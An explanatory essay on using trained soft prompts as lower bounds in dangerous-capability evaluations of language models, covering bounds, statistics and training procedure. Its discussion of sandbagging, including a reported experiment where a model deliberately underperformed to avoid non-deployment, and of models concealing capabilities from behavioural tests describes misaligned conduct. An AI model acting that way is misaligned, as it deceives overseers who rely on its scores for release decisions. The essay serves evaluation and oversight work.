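# Soft prompts as a lower bound on hidden dangerous capabilities in language models

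## Hidden capabilities and what a soft prompt is

A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) that a researcher trains and then inserts into a language model's input where words would normally go. The model stays unchanged. Researchers at Stanford and Google developed the technique in 2021 to adapt one large model to many tasks without the expense of retraining it for each one. In *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, Ross Nordby (2025) proposed using soft prompts to find out whether a model has a skill that it does not show under ordinary prompting. Evaluators worry about such hidden capabilities mainly when they could do serious harm, so the proposal belongs to dangerous-capability evaluation.

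In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) distinguish dangerous-capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do, from alignment evaluation, which measures its propensity to use its abilities harmfully. Their list of dangerous capabilities includes exploiting software vulnerabilities, manipulating people, helping someone build a biological weapon and escaping the environment in which the developer runs the model. They advise developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues goals its developer did not intend. Under their plan, the results help a developer decide whether to pause a training run, whether to release the finished model and how tightly to secure it.

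A low score on a hacking test matters a lot because it helps to clear the model for release, even when the model has the skill. A high score is unwelcome but fairly easy to interpret, because the model did the hacking.

### Why a low score is ambiguous

A man who stands in front of a locked door for ten minutes without opening it may not know how to pick a lock. Similarly, a model may fail a task because it lacks the skill, and this is the only explanation that should reassure anyone. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, calls failures of this kind "real" in its guidelines for evaluators. Its examples include a lack of domain knowledge and faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, for which no obvious fix exists.

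A model can also fail a test because the test was set up badly. METR calls such failures "spurious", and one of its examples is a bug that cuts off the task instructions before they reach the model. A poor set-up can have a very large effect on results, as shown by ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when it was allowed to keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game. This is a developer's account of its own product, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, has since published a similar gap. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives the later model 62.7 percent with the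 standard harness (the software that carries puzzles to the model and moves back) and 99.9 percent with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Tests of hacking also run through a harness, so a poor set-up could lower their scores too.

A model can also fail a test of a harmful skill by refusing to answer, which is to be expected because developers train models to decline harmful requests. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *FUSE* that "a model may know hazardous facts and still refuse". They tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological hazards and found that models with comparable knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted persistent pressure. Filters in the software around the models also dropped requests without any reply, at rates of up to 78.6 percent, so an evaluator who marked those as wrong answers would be grading the filter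 instead of the model.

A model may also hide a capability by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on an evaluation. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary failure and safety-motivated refusal because a sandbagging model suppresses the skill strategically and only in some contexts. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. The model scored lower than it did without that condition, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform. Because the researchers supplied the motive, the experiment shows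 that a model can sandbag, but not how often one would do so unprompted. METR points out that a developer could also tweak a model to fail the specific tasks in an evaluation while keeping most of the underlying ability, which would require no scheming by the model.

Sandbagging is the hardest of these cases to recognise because it looks like a missing skill. Clinicians who suspect a patient of feigning memory loss ask questions with a fixed set of possible answers. A patient who does not know the answers will score at about chance, so one who scores well below chance must know the right answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this test to small language models instructed to underperform, but the models favoured answers in certain positions rather than avoiding the correct ones. Evaluators therefore cannot rely on below-chance scores to detect sandbagging.

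They can try harder to bring the skill out through elicitation, which is any procedure meant to get a model's best possible performance on a task. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's own techniques, which include better prompts, access to tools such as a command line, and choosing the best of several attempts. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for AI requires its signatories to use elicitation at least as good as the state of the art, to minimise "under-elicitation and model deception".

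Nordby starts from an obvious weakness of elicitation with ordinary text. A prompt that brings out a skill shows that the model has it, but a prompt that fails is very weak evidence that the skill is missing, because a different prompt might have worked and nobody can try them all. He suggests searching for prompts using the same kind of mathematical procedure that trained the model.

### From words to vectors

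Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a table to convert each token into a fixed vector called its embedding. In the largest version of T5, a language model from Google, each embedding has 4,096 numbers. The network's layers combine and transform the embeddings using the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. The final layer produces a probability for each possible next token.

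Training adjusts numbers by gradient descent. Suppose the correct answer to a question is "Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 2 percent. A formula converts that probability into a number called the loss, which is large when the right answer gets a low probability. The training program then uses calculus to find whether slightly raising or slightly lowering each adjustable number would reduce the loss. It makes those small changes, moves to another batch of questions and repeats the process thousands of times. In ordinary training, the adjustable numbers are the model's weights. To train a soft prompt, the researcher freezes the weights, so that they stay the same, and lets the program adjust only a few extra vectors in the input.

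Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, write this down compactly. A question of *n* tokens becomes a matrix *X* with *n* rows, one embedding to a row. The soft prompt is another matrix *P* with *p* rows of the same width. The program stacks *P* on top of *X*, feeds the combined matrix through the network, and looks for the *P* that makes the correct output *Y* most probable:

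$$\max_{P}\ \Pr_{\theta}(Y \mid [P; X])$$

The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, which stay fixed. For the largest T5, a five-token soft prompt has 20,480 trainable numbers, compared with 11 billion weights in the model.

Each token of a text prompt has to take one of the embeddings in the model's table, whereas gradient descent can set the vectors of a soft prompt to any values. Those values may match no word, so nobody could type a soft prompt into a chat window. Soft prompts are also harder to interpret. When Lester and colleagues looked up the words nearest to their trained vectors, they often found the answer labels they had used as starting values, but they could not interpret the prompts beyond that.

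Other ways of eliciting a skill intervene more or less deeply in the model than a soft prompt does, and the deeper ones need more access. Few-shot prompting adds a handful of solved examples to the text. Fine-tuning trains the model further, changing its weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training small added matrices. Weight access means having the model's parameters or an interface that computes gradients through them.

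| Method | What it changes | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | The words in the input | Ordinary use of the model |
| Few-shot examples | The words in the input, which now include solved tasks | Ordinary use, plus some solved tasks |
| Soft prompt | The vectors in the input, which need not match any word | Weight access, and a way to insert vectors among the input embeddings |
| LoRA | The model's internal operation, through small trained matrices | Weight access |
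| Full fine-tuning | All of the model's weights | Weight access, and storage for a second copy of the model |

### From cheap adaptation to evaluation

The researchers who devised these methods in 2021 were trying to save storage. Fine-tuning produces a complete new copy of a model for every task, which takes up a lot of space when the model has 175 billion parameters, as GPT-3 did. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) started from the observation that context can steer a model without altering it. For example, putting "Barack" in front makes "Obama" far more probable. They thought some context might steer a model to perform an entire task. Plain instructions failed to do this in their preliminary trials with GPT-2 and BART, two models of the period, so they used gradient descent to construct the context out of vectors, which they likened to "virtual tokens". With about 0.1 percent as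 many trainable parameters as fine-tuning, the method did comparably well at turning tables of data into sentences. It did somewhat worse at summarising news articles, scoring 35.05 against fine-tuning's 37.25 on a standard measure of overlap with a reference summary.

Prefix-tuning supplies trained vectors to every layer of the network. Lester and colleagues kept only the vectors at the input and called this prompt tuning. They tested it on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. It did worse than fine-tuning on small models, but the gap shrank as the models grew and disappeared at 11 billion parameters. A T5 model with a soft prompt also beat GPT-3 with few-shot examples, although GPT-3 was more than 220 times its size.

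This is good news for an engineer, but an evaluator has to ask where the performance came from. In a footnote, Lester and colleagues report that they also tried the text prompts written for GPT-3 on their T5 models, which did far worse than GPT-3 models of comparable size. Trained vectors got better performance from the same frozen weights than the text prompts did. A hidden capability would produce this result, but so would training the soft prompt to do a task the model couldn't already do. The researchers had trained each soft prompt for 30,000 steps on examples of the same task they then tested it on.

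Nordby, an independent researcher, posted his proposal on an online forum in February 2024, with a link to the paper, and added the paper to the preprint server arXiv in May 2025. The paper's experiments are small, on models of up to 1.1 billion parameters. He prefers soft prompts to LoRA and similar methods because those methods modify the model's internal operation and so may introduce skills the original model did not have. This makes them a poor guide to what that model could already do. A soft prompt changes only the input. He objects to prefix-tuning for the same reason as LoRA, since it also intervenes in the inner layers.

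Nordby's reason is attractive, but the input can contribute something of substance even when the model's weights are frozen. Li and Liang point out that a vector at the input affects activity in all the layers above it and at every later token. The input can also supply information the model lacked. If someone pastes the answer key to an exam into a text prompt, the model will pass with its weights unchanged, but no one would conclude that it already knew the subject. A soft prompt of 20,480 numbers can hold a good deal of information, and gradient descent fills it with whatever lowers the loss on the training examples. The case for using soft prompts as evidence of hidden capabilities depends on whether Nordby's reason still holds given this difficulty.

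## Deciding what the score is a lower bound on

Suppose an evaluator tests a model that solves almost none of a collection of hacking exercises under ordinary prompting. She trains a soft prompt on some of the exercises, and with it the model solves 60 percent of the held-out ones. That score is a lower bound on the model's "hacking ability" in only some senses of the term. It could mean what a thief with the model's weights could get out of it, what an ordinary user could get by typing, or what the model could do before she trained the soft prompt.

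### What vectors can do and what text can do

A text prompt reaches the network as a sequence of embeddings, and a researcher could set the vectors of a soft prompt to exactly those embeddings. The best soft prompt of a given length therefore does at least as well as the best text prompt of the same length in the same position. Let $s_{\text{text}}(p)$ be the best score that any text prompt of *p* tokens can get on some set of tasks, and $s_{\text{soft}}(p)$ the best score that any soft prompt of *p* vectors can get. Let $s_{\text{found}}$ be the score of the *p*-vector soft prompt that training actually produced. Then

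$$s_{\text{text}}(p) \le s_{\text{soft}}(p) \qquad \text{and} \qquad s_{\text{found}} \le s_{\text{soft}}(p)$$

Li and Liang state the left-hand inequality, noting that tuning the input embeddings sets an upper bound on what a search over text prompts could achieve. The right-hand inequality holds because training may stop short of the best prompt. Li and Liang found their training very sensitive to the starting values and the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. Nordby reports that he could not train most of his tasks to convergence, the point at which further training stops helping.

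Neither inequality compares $s_{\text{text}}$ with $s_{\text{found}}$. The 60 percent is a lower bound on the score someone can get by putting vectors into the model's input, but not on the score they can get by typing, which may be much lower. The typed score could also be higher if the soft prompt was trained badly or if the typed prompt is longer than the soft prompt. A user who pastes in a fifty-page manual could outscore even the best possible 20-vector soft prompt.

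Soft prompts can change a model's behavior much more than written instructions do. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of models from before and after a round of reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers). They trained a 256-vector soft prompt to make the earlier model behave like the later one. For one pair trained on mathematics, the soft prompt closed 86.8 percent of the gap between the two models' next-token probabilities, mainly by making the earlier model question and check its intermediate results. Written instructions to check its work closed at most 2.1 percent of the gap.

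A few written instructions are a tiny sample of all possible text, so a better one might have come closer to the soft prompt's score. But automated searches for text have also done worse than soft prompts. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) compared soft prompts with AutoPrompt, a program that uses gradients to choose real tokens, and the soft prompts did better when trained and tested on the same model.

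Nobody can settle this by trying every text prompt, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² prompts of just five tokens. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that deciding whether some text prompt of manageable length gets a model to a given loss is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. This is a worst-case result, so a good prompt may still be easy to find for a particular model.

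They also prove that, for some sets of questions, text prompts of manageable length cannot steer any transformer (the type of network behind current language models) to every possible set of answers. Earlier theorems that they cite show, under different assumptions, that soft prompts can make a transformer memorise any finite set of answers. In principle, then, a soft prompt can supply the answers itself.

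Nordby writes that a text prompt with a similar effect to a given soft prompt "often exists" in principle. He did not test this, and given the later work, an evaluator shouldn't assume it.

### Four claims that the score might support

An evaluator with a good soft-prompt score may want to make any of the following claims. They need quite different evidence.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Someone with the weights and the same training data can get this performance | The score on a held-out test set |
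| The model already contained the skill | The score, and controls which show that training did not teach the skill |
| Some text prompt brings the skill out | A text prompt that does so on held-out tasks |
| The model would use the skill unprompted | Some other kind of test, since the score has no bearing on it |

The soft prompt proves that someone with the weights and the data can get this performance, because they can repeat the training. This holds whether the prompt drew out a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. If the model learned to hack from 2,000 exercises, a thief with the weights and the same exercises can teach it too. For a model whose weights anyone can download, this may be all the evaluator needs to know.

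Someone with access to the weights could also do better than the soft prompt by fine-tuning the model. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) argue on theoretical grounds in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* that prompting has some limits that only changing the weights can overcome.

The words "the same training data" matter because a score can depend on data that not everyone can get. Zhang and colleagues raised one model from 24.9 to 45.65 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, using successful solutions from a stronger model as training data. The result was slightly above the stronger model's own score of 44.05 percent, but someone without access to that model could not have produced the training data. An evaluator who trains on a stronger model's output, or on a private collection of exploits, should say so, because the result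 applies to people who can get comparable data.

People who worry about hidden capabilities are interested in the claim that the model already had the skill, so it matters a great deal whether the prompt taught anything. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) warns that a trained prefix may learn the target task itself. The researchers trained prefixes on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had no skills to reveal, and still scored well above chance, apparently because the prefix had learned the most common answer. The evaluator needs controls of this kind before she can attribute her 60 percent to the model.

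An evaluator can claim that some text prompt brings out the skill only after finding one. Looking up the words nearest to the trained vectors is not a reliable way to find it, and doing so told Lester and colleagues little. In six models, Zhang and colleagues found that 84 to 100 percent of the vectors were still nearest to their starting word after training, although in five of the six the vectors had moved far from those words. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) cites earlier findings that the nearest words can even contradict the task, and that soft prompts lie away from natural language in the embedding space. A high soft-prompt score can still justify a longer search for a text prompt. Once someone has found one that works, its own held-out score is the lower bound on the performance that text prompts can elicit.

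The score cannot show that the model would use the skill unprompted. Gradient descent shaped the vectors only to make the right answers more probable, and would have done so whether the model readily hacked or strongly tended to avoid it. Claims about what the model tends to do require what Shevlane and colleagues call alignment evaluation.

### Why a failed search gives no upper bound

Now suppose the soft prompt fails, and the model solves 10 percent of the exercises. The developer has decided to release the model if it can solve fewer than half. A score of 60 percent would have ruled out release, allowing for sampling error, but a score of 10 percent doesn't show that the model is below the threshold, because it is only another lower bound. To show that, the developer needs an upper bound, a score the model won't exceed no matter who uses it.

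*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) attributes this to a difference between fields. Most AI research tries to show what a system can do, whereas safety research has to show what nobody can make it do. The paper adds that a safety researcher learns less from a benchmark score of 99.9 percent than from the 0.1 percent of cases that failed.

No text prompt of *p* tokens can score higher than the best soft prompt of that length, so $s_{\text{soft}}(p)$ would supply the missing upper bound. But the evaluator only knows $s_{\text{found}}$, which is at most $s_{\text{soft}}(p)$. If $s_{\text{found}}$ is 10 percent, the best soft prompt might score 12 percent or 95 percent, and so might the best text prompt.

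Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example of a low score that better elicitation later raised. On a test called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of buffer overflows, a class of software flaws. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the software and tools around it. The model exploited 71 percent of the flaws in a single attempt and all of them when it had several, so the first score was far below what it could do. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds, since there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the best performance.

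Nordby is more hopeful about soft prompts. He argues that a model trained by gradient descent is transparent to the optimizer that trained it, and so cannot hide features of its implementation from soft prompts. If this were right, a failed search would come close to giving an upper bound. The argument seems too quick to me, because the original training could change every weight, while a soft prompt can change only the input. Following the gradient also may not lead to the best prompt, even when the gradient can be computed.

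*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a more general argument against upper bounds. A model that notices a difference between two inputs can answer as if it had not, but a model that does not notice the difference has to treat both inputs alike, so it cannot pretend to notice. Behavioural tests can therefore show that a model draws a distinction, but they cannot show that it fails to draw one unless the model cooperates. The proof assumes that the model can work out whatever replies the pretence requires, so real models may be worse at concealment than the theorem permits. Even so, a developer who infers from poor scores that a skill is missing is assuming that the model was not concealing it.

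### Bounding people and bounding inputs

Some evaluators nevertheless treat an upper bound as the goal. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound on how dangerously a model will perform in a particular deployment. The evaluator justifies this bound by arguing that the test was at least as severe as anything the model will face in that deployment. The post distinguishes two versions of this argument.

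The post uses the term "human-bounding elicitation" for attempts to bound what people can do with the model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building tools around it. A team of testers stands in for the attackers, and the argument depends on the testers being more capable than the attackers. In the post's hypothetical example, a team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled.

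Soft prompts can strengthen this argument when attackers have only text access, because the testers have a tool that the attackers lack. If the testers train soft prompts with plenty of data and computing power and still fail to elicit the capability, an attacker is less likely to succeed with a text prompt. Barnett and Thiergart make a similar point about testers who can fine-tune the model, and warn that the advantage disappears if the weights leak. The argument compares the testers' effort and skill with the attackers', so it can fail if an attacker writes a much longer prompt than the testers' soft prompt or thinks of a better set of tools, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo.

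Generalization-bounding elicitation addresses the risk that something in the inputs during deployment will unlock dangerous behaviour, even without an attacker. For example, a model might sandbag on a test and then perform well on a real computer network. Counting contractors doesn't help here, because evaluators have to match the model's own skill. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that a misaligned model acting on its own could use abilities that no human evaluator had elicited.

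Redwood Research discusses training the model on the dangerous task as one remedy for underperformance, and lists a soft prompt as one thing this training can adjust. To treat a low score after training as an upper bound, the evaluator has to argue that the model would have underperformed on the training tasks as well as the test tasks, and that training would have removed the underperformance. A failed soft-prompt search does not establish either claim by itself.

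### Putting a number on the lower bound

The evaluator does not know $s_{\text{found}}$ exactly either, because she measured it on a limited number of exercises. Suppose that 60 percent was 120 out of 200 held-out exercises. A different 200 from the same source might have given her 112 or 131. The Wilson interval is a standard way to allow for this. With $\hat p$ for the observed share, *n* for the number of tasks and *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its two ends are

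$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For a score of 120 out of 200, the interval is 59.8 percent plus or minus 6.7 points, or about 53 to 67 percent. An evaluator who claims a lower bound should report 53 percent. The true rate falls below the lower end of such an interval in only about one sample in forty.

The upper end of 67 percent is a bound on how well this one soft prompt would do on more exercises from the same source. Another prompt might do better, so 67 percent is not an upper bound on the model's ability.

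The calculation assumes that the evaluator drew the exercises independently. If her 200 exercises are ten small variations on each of 20 programs, she has much less evidence than 200 independent exercises would provide, and the lower bound should be lower. She doesn't need to average over several training runs, however, because one prompt that works shows that the performance is achievable, even if nine other runs failed.

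The evaluator must not use the test set to decide which run worked. Suppose the test has 100 questions with four options each, and the model guesses at random under each of 20 useless prompts. Each prompt has an expected score of 25 percent, with a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. The highest of 20 such scores tends to be nearly two standard deviations above the average, so the best prompt should score about 33 percent. If the evaluator chooses that prompt and reports its score on the same 100 questions, she will overstate the model's ability by about eight points.

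The Wilson interval does not correct for her choosing the best of 20 prompts. In about four cases out of ten, the best of 20 useless prompts gets 34 or more questions right, which puts even the lower end of its interval above 25 percent. She can fix this by choosing the best prompt on one set of questions and testing it once on another, where a useless prompt is again expected to score 25 percent. If she has no more questions, she can instead require more confidence for each prompt by dividing the permitted error by 20, the number of prompts. In the hacking example, if 120 out of 200 was the score of the best of 20 prompts, chosen on those same exercises, this correction would lower the bound from 53 to about 49 percent.

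An evaluator can also choose learning rates, prompt lengths and checkpoints (copies saved at different moments in training) this way. Zhang and colleagues report that their soft prompts recovered at least 90 percent of the stronger model's gain in 22 of 23 settings, but acknowledge that they selected several of the reported results, including checkpoints, on the evaluation benchmarks. In one setting the soft prompt recovered 200 percent of the gain, but the stronger model had gained only 2.6 points on a test of 89 tasks, or roughly two tasks, so a little luck could change the percentage a lot. The larger improvements, such as the 21 points on SWE-bench Verified, are much harder to explain by selection.

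Yu and colleagues provide a guarantee that covers every text prompt up to a given length at once, however the evaluator chose it. With probability 1 − δ, the share of tasks that a prompt solves in the sample differs from its share in the whole population by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{8L\ln(T+1)} + \sqrt{0.5\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here *L* is the maximum prompt length, *T* the vocabulary size and *N* the number of sampled tasks, and a task counts as solved if its loss is low enough. For five-token prompts, a vocabulary of 32,000 and 95 percent confidence, the evaluator would need about 47,000 tasks to keep the difference within ten points. With 200 tasks, the formula allows a difference of more than 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

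Longer prompts can overfit, at least in principle. Yu and colleagues construct cases in which a text prompt fits the sample but fails almost everywhere else, and by their formula 83 tokens would be enough to do this with a sample of 200 tasks. Their guarantee relies on a finite vocabulary, so it does not apply directly to soft prompts, whose vectors can take any value. It is far easier to keep a test set that was not used to train or choose the prompt.

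### From exercises to harm

Even a careful estimate of 53 percent measures performance only on the exercises. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model which answers 60 percent of a standardised set of cybersecurity questions should do about as well on further questions from that set, but that real tasks do not come from such a set. An exercise may point the model to the faulty function in a short program, while a real attacker has to find it among a million lines of code without setting off an alarm. A model that scores 53 percent on the exercises could therefore fail at almost every real attack. The score can also underestimate the model's real ability, because real attackers can try approaches that the exercises ruled out.

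Shevlane and colleagues add that the danger depends on things outside the model. The model might use other models as tools, including some not yet released, or society might be less resilient than expected. A lower bound on a test score is therefore not a lower bound on harm. Redwood Research treats inferring the real risk from the test task as a separate step in an evaluation, which needs its own argument.

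Grading errors can also invalidate the bound. Mahran notes that replacing the judge can change a benchmark score even when the answers stay the same. If an automated judge accepts exploits that do not work, some of the 120 successes are false, and the Wilson interval does not account for that.

Readers need to know how the evaluator got her number. In *Frontier Lag*, a survey of published evaluations, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is really a claim about one testing configuration. Only 21.2 percent of the full-text articles on reasoning models that they examined disclosed whether reasoning was turned on. The evaluator in the example could write that the model, with a 20-vector soft prompt trained on 2,000 exercises, solves at least 53 percent of exercises from the same collection, at 95 percent confidence.

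## Training the soft prompt and interpreting its length

In the hacking example, the evaluator reported that a model with a trained soft prompt solves at least 53 percent of exercises like hers. She got that number by choosing and dividing the exercises, training a few dozen prompts and picking one of them. Nordby proposes using the same runs to measure how many vectors a prompt needs before it works. He treats this count as a sign of how close the model already was to the behaviour. Poor training lowers the score and makes the model look further from the behaviour than it is.

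### Preparing the exercises

The evaluator needs a task with answers she can score. For hacking exercises, a program can run the model's exploit and check whether it gains access. If she has to use another language model as the judge, she should compare its verdicts with human ones on a sample of answers. NAAIMES, a network of government AI bodies in nine countries and the European Union, recommends this comparison in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

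The evaluator needs a written solution to every training exercise, because gradient descent adjusts the soft prompt to make a particular text more probable. The loss measures how improbable that text is under the model, not whether the model can solve the exercise. An exploit that differs from the written solution may work and still have a high loss. She should therefore train on the loss but base her claims about capability on the score.

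Next she divides the exercises into a training set for adjusting the vectors, a selection set for choosing among the trained prompts, and a test set for the score she reports. With 2,400 exercises she might use 2,000, 200 and 200. NAAIMES recommends a similar division for elicitation in general, with two to five items for trying things out by hand, 70 to 80 percent for tuning and the rest for the final evaluation. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb, since the number of items in a set matters more than its share of the total.

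If the collection contains ten variations on each program, a random split would put nearly every program in both the training set and the test set, and the vectors could pick up details of particular programs. Putting all the variations of a program in the same set is safer, and keeping whole classes of software flaw out of training is safer still. The table-to-text data that Li and Liang used is an example of the second approach. The training tables covered nine categories of subject, such as monuments. Half of the test tables came from those categories and half from five new ones, so the researchers could see how well a prompt worked on unfamiliar topics.

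### Training the vectors

The evaluator now inserts *n* vectors into the input, each with *d* numbers, where *d* is the width of the model's embeddings. Together they form a matrix *P*. She looks for the *P* that minimises the loss on the training set:

$$\min_{P \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times d}} \; -\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D_{\text{train}}} \;\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log \Pr\nolimits_{\theta}\!\left(y_i \mid [P; X],\, y_{<i}\right)$$

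Each training example consists of an exercise *x*, whose embeddings are *X*, and its written solution *y*. The loss is the sum, over the tokens of the solution, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token after the soft prompt, the exercise and the earlier tokens of the solution. A token with a probability of 2 percent adds 3.9 to the loss, and one with a probability of 90 percent adds 0.1. The model's weights θ stay frozen, so gradient descent adjusts only the soft prompt. If the prompt has 16 vectors and the model's embeddings have 4,096 numbers each, that is 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers.

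During training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have generated different ones. In the test it continues from its own output, so one early mistake can make the rest of the answer wrong. This is another reason to score complete answers as well as measure the loss.

Training so few numbers still requires running the whole model and calculating gradients back through it to the input, so it doesn't reduce computation proportionally. Each pass through 22,000 examples took Li and Liang 0.2 hours with prefix-tuning and 0.3 hours with fine-tuning.

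Before training, the evaluator can check her code by setting the vectors to the embeddings of an ordinary sentence. The model should then respond as it does when she types that sentence in the same place. If it doesn't, the code is probably inserting the vectors incorrectly.

The vectors can start as the embeddings of real words or as random numbers, which Nordby used for one of his models. The random seed determines any random starting values and the order of the examples, so changing it gives a different training run. The evaluator should repeat the training with several seeds, prompt lengths and learning rates. For example, four lengths, three learning rates and three seeds make 36 runs. She then picks the prompt that performs best on the selection set and tests it once on the test set, which avoids the selection bias described earlier.

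Published learning rates are only a rough starting point. Nordby used 0.001 for every task, while Li and Liang's default for prefix-tuning was 0.00005. Li and Liang also found that training the prefix directly was unstable and gave slightly worse results. They instead trained a smaller matrix and a neural network that converted it into the prefix, then discarded the network after training. An evaluator whose runs keep failing could try this.

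### Baselines and records

An evaluator can't conclude much from a soft-prompt score of 60 percent without knowing what other methods score with the same model. She should write and improve a text prompt, try few-shot prompts made from the training exercises, and train a LoRA on the same training set. She should use the selection set to choose the best version of each, as she did for the soft prompt.

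If the text prompt and the soft prompt both score 60 percent, the skill was never hidden from ordinary users, and the soft prompt has added nothing. If the text prompt scores 5 percent and the soft prompt 60, the gap needs explaining, provided the evaluator put real effort into the text prompt. If LoRA scores 80 percent and the soft prompt 60, LoRA may have taught the model something new, or the soft-prompt search may have missed a better prompt.

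The AI Security Institute drew up a checklist to standardise elicitation experiments among its teams. Under the checklist, researchers establish a suitable baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They guard against data leakage, in which test material gets into the training data, and look for glaring failures they can fix. They also record results, including negative ones, in a consistent format so that colleagues do not repeat failed experiments. With soft prompts, negative results also help others judge a low score, because they show how thoroughly the evaluator searched.

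NAAIMES, which refers evaluators to the institute's protocol, also recommends starting with small runs to catch mistakes and recording every setting tried or discarded, with the reasons. Evaluators should also save the full inputs and outputs, and label each run as debugging, development or final. For a soft prompt, the record should include the seed, the starting values and the trained vectors, because nobody can copy the vectors out of a report as they could a text prompt.

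The record should also say where the vectors went in the input. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), researchers trained ten vectors to make a two-billion-parameter model add or multiply a list of numbers without being told to. When they asked the model in English to explain the vectors without the training context, it produced fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other unrelated text. When they kept that context, they could recover a description of the task that was often exactly right. Reusing the vectors in a different position may therefore give a much worse result.

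### Conditional distance and saturation

Nordby uses the length of a soft prompt to measure what he calls conditional distance. He chooses a target loss *T* and asks for the smallest number of vectors that reaches it. If *L*(*M*, *D*, *n*) is the loss of model *M* on data *D* with *n* trained vectors, the conditional distance is

$$C(M, D, T) = \min\{\,n : L(M, D, n) \le T\,\}$$

Every extra token in the input places another condition on the model's prediction of what comes next. Nordby reasons that a behaviour which needs only one optimised vector is "natural" to the model, while one that needs hundreds is far from anything it would normally do. If no number of vectors is enough, he says, it may be impossible to produce the behaviour through the input.

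Training may not find the best prompt, so an evaluator can measure only an upper bound on this distance. If her 16-vector prompt reaches the target, a better-trained prompt of four vectors might have reached it too.

Many tasks have no obvious target loss. For these, Nordby looks for the point of conditional saturation, beyond which extra vectors stop making a meaningful difference. His printed formula has a mistake in it. It declares saturation when *L*(*n* + 1) − *L*(*n*) is at most a small number ε, but this difference is negative whenever an extra vector lowers the loss, so the condition is met even if the improvement is enormous. In one of his chess experiments the first vector cut the loss from 2.99 to 1.95, a difference of −1.04, and the formula would declare the prompt saturated before that vector was added. The subtraction should go the other way:

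$$S(M, D) = \min\{\,n : L(M, D, n) - L(M, D, n+1) \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

This means that adding one more vector lowers the loss by at most ε. Nordby uses this interpretation when he discusses his results, so the mistake does not affect his conclusions.

The corrected formula can still put saturation at too short a length. With TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), Nordby's first vector raised the loss from 2.3097 to 2.3423, so the formula would put saturation at zero vectors, yet four vectors lowered the loss to 2.2916. An evaluator should therefore look at the whole curve of loss against length instead of stopping at the first vector that doesn't lower the loss.

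### Nordby's experiments

Nordby tested TinyLlama and three Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. He ran everything on a single consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. For most tasks, he used prompts of 1, 4, 16 and 64 vectors. He measured the loss on held-out data. He stopped most runs before they converged because he lacked computing power. His tables give one loss for each combination of task, model and length, so they do not show how much the results varied between seeds.

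| Task and model | No prompt | 1 vector | 4 vectors | 16 vectors | 64 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text from the training data, 410M | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Repeating a one-token string, 410M | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeating a five-token string, 410M | 17.3 | 2.24 | 1.56 | 1.40 | 0.0236 |
| Repeating a nine-token string, 410M | 15.46 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |
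| Predicting eight tokens ahead, 410M | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
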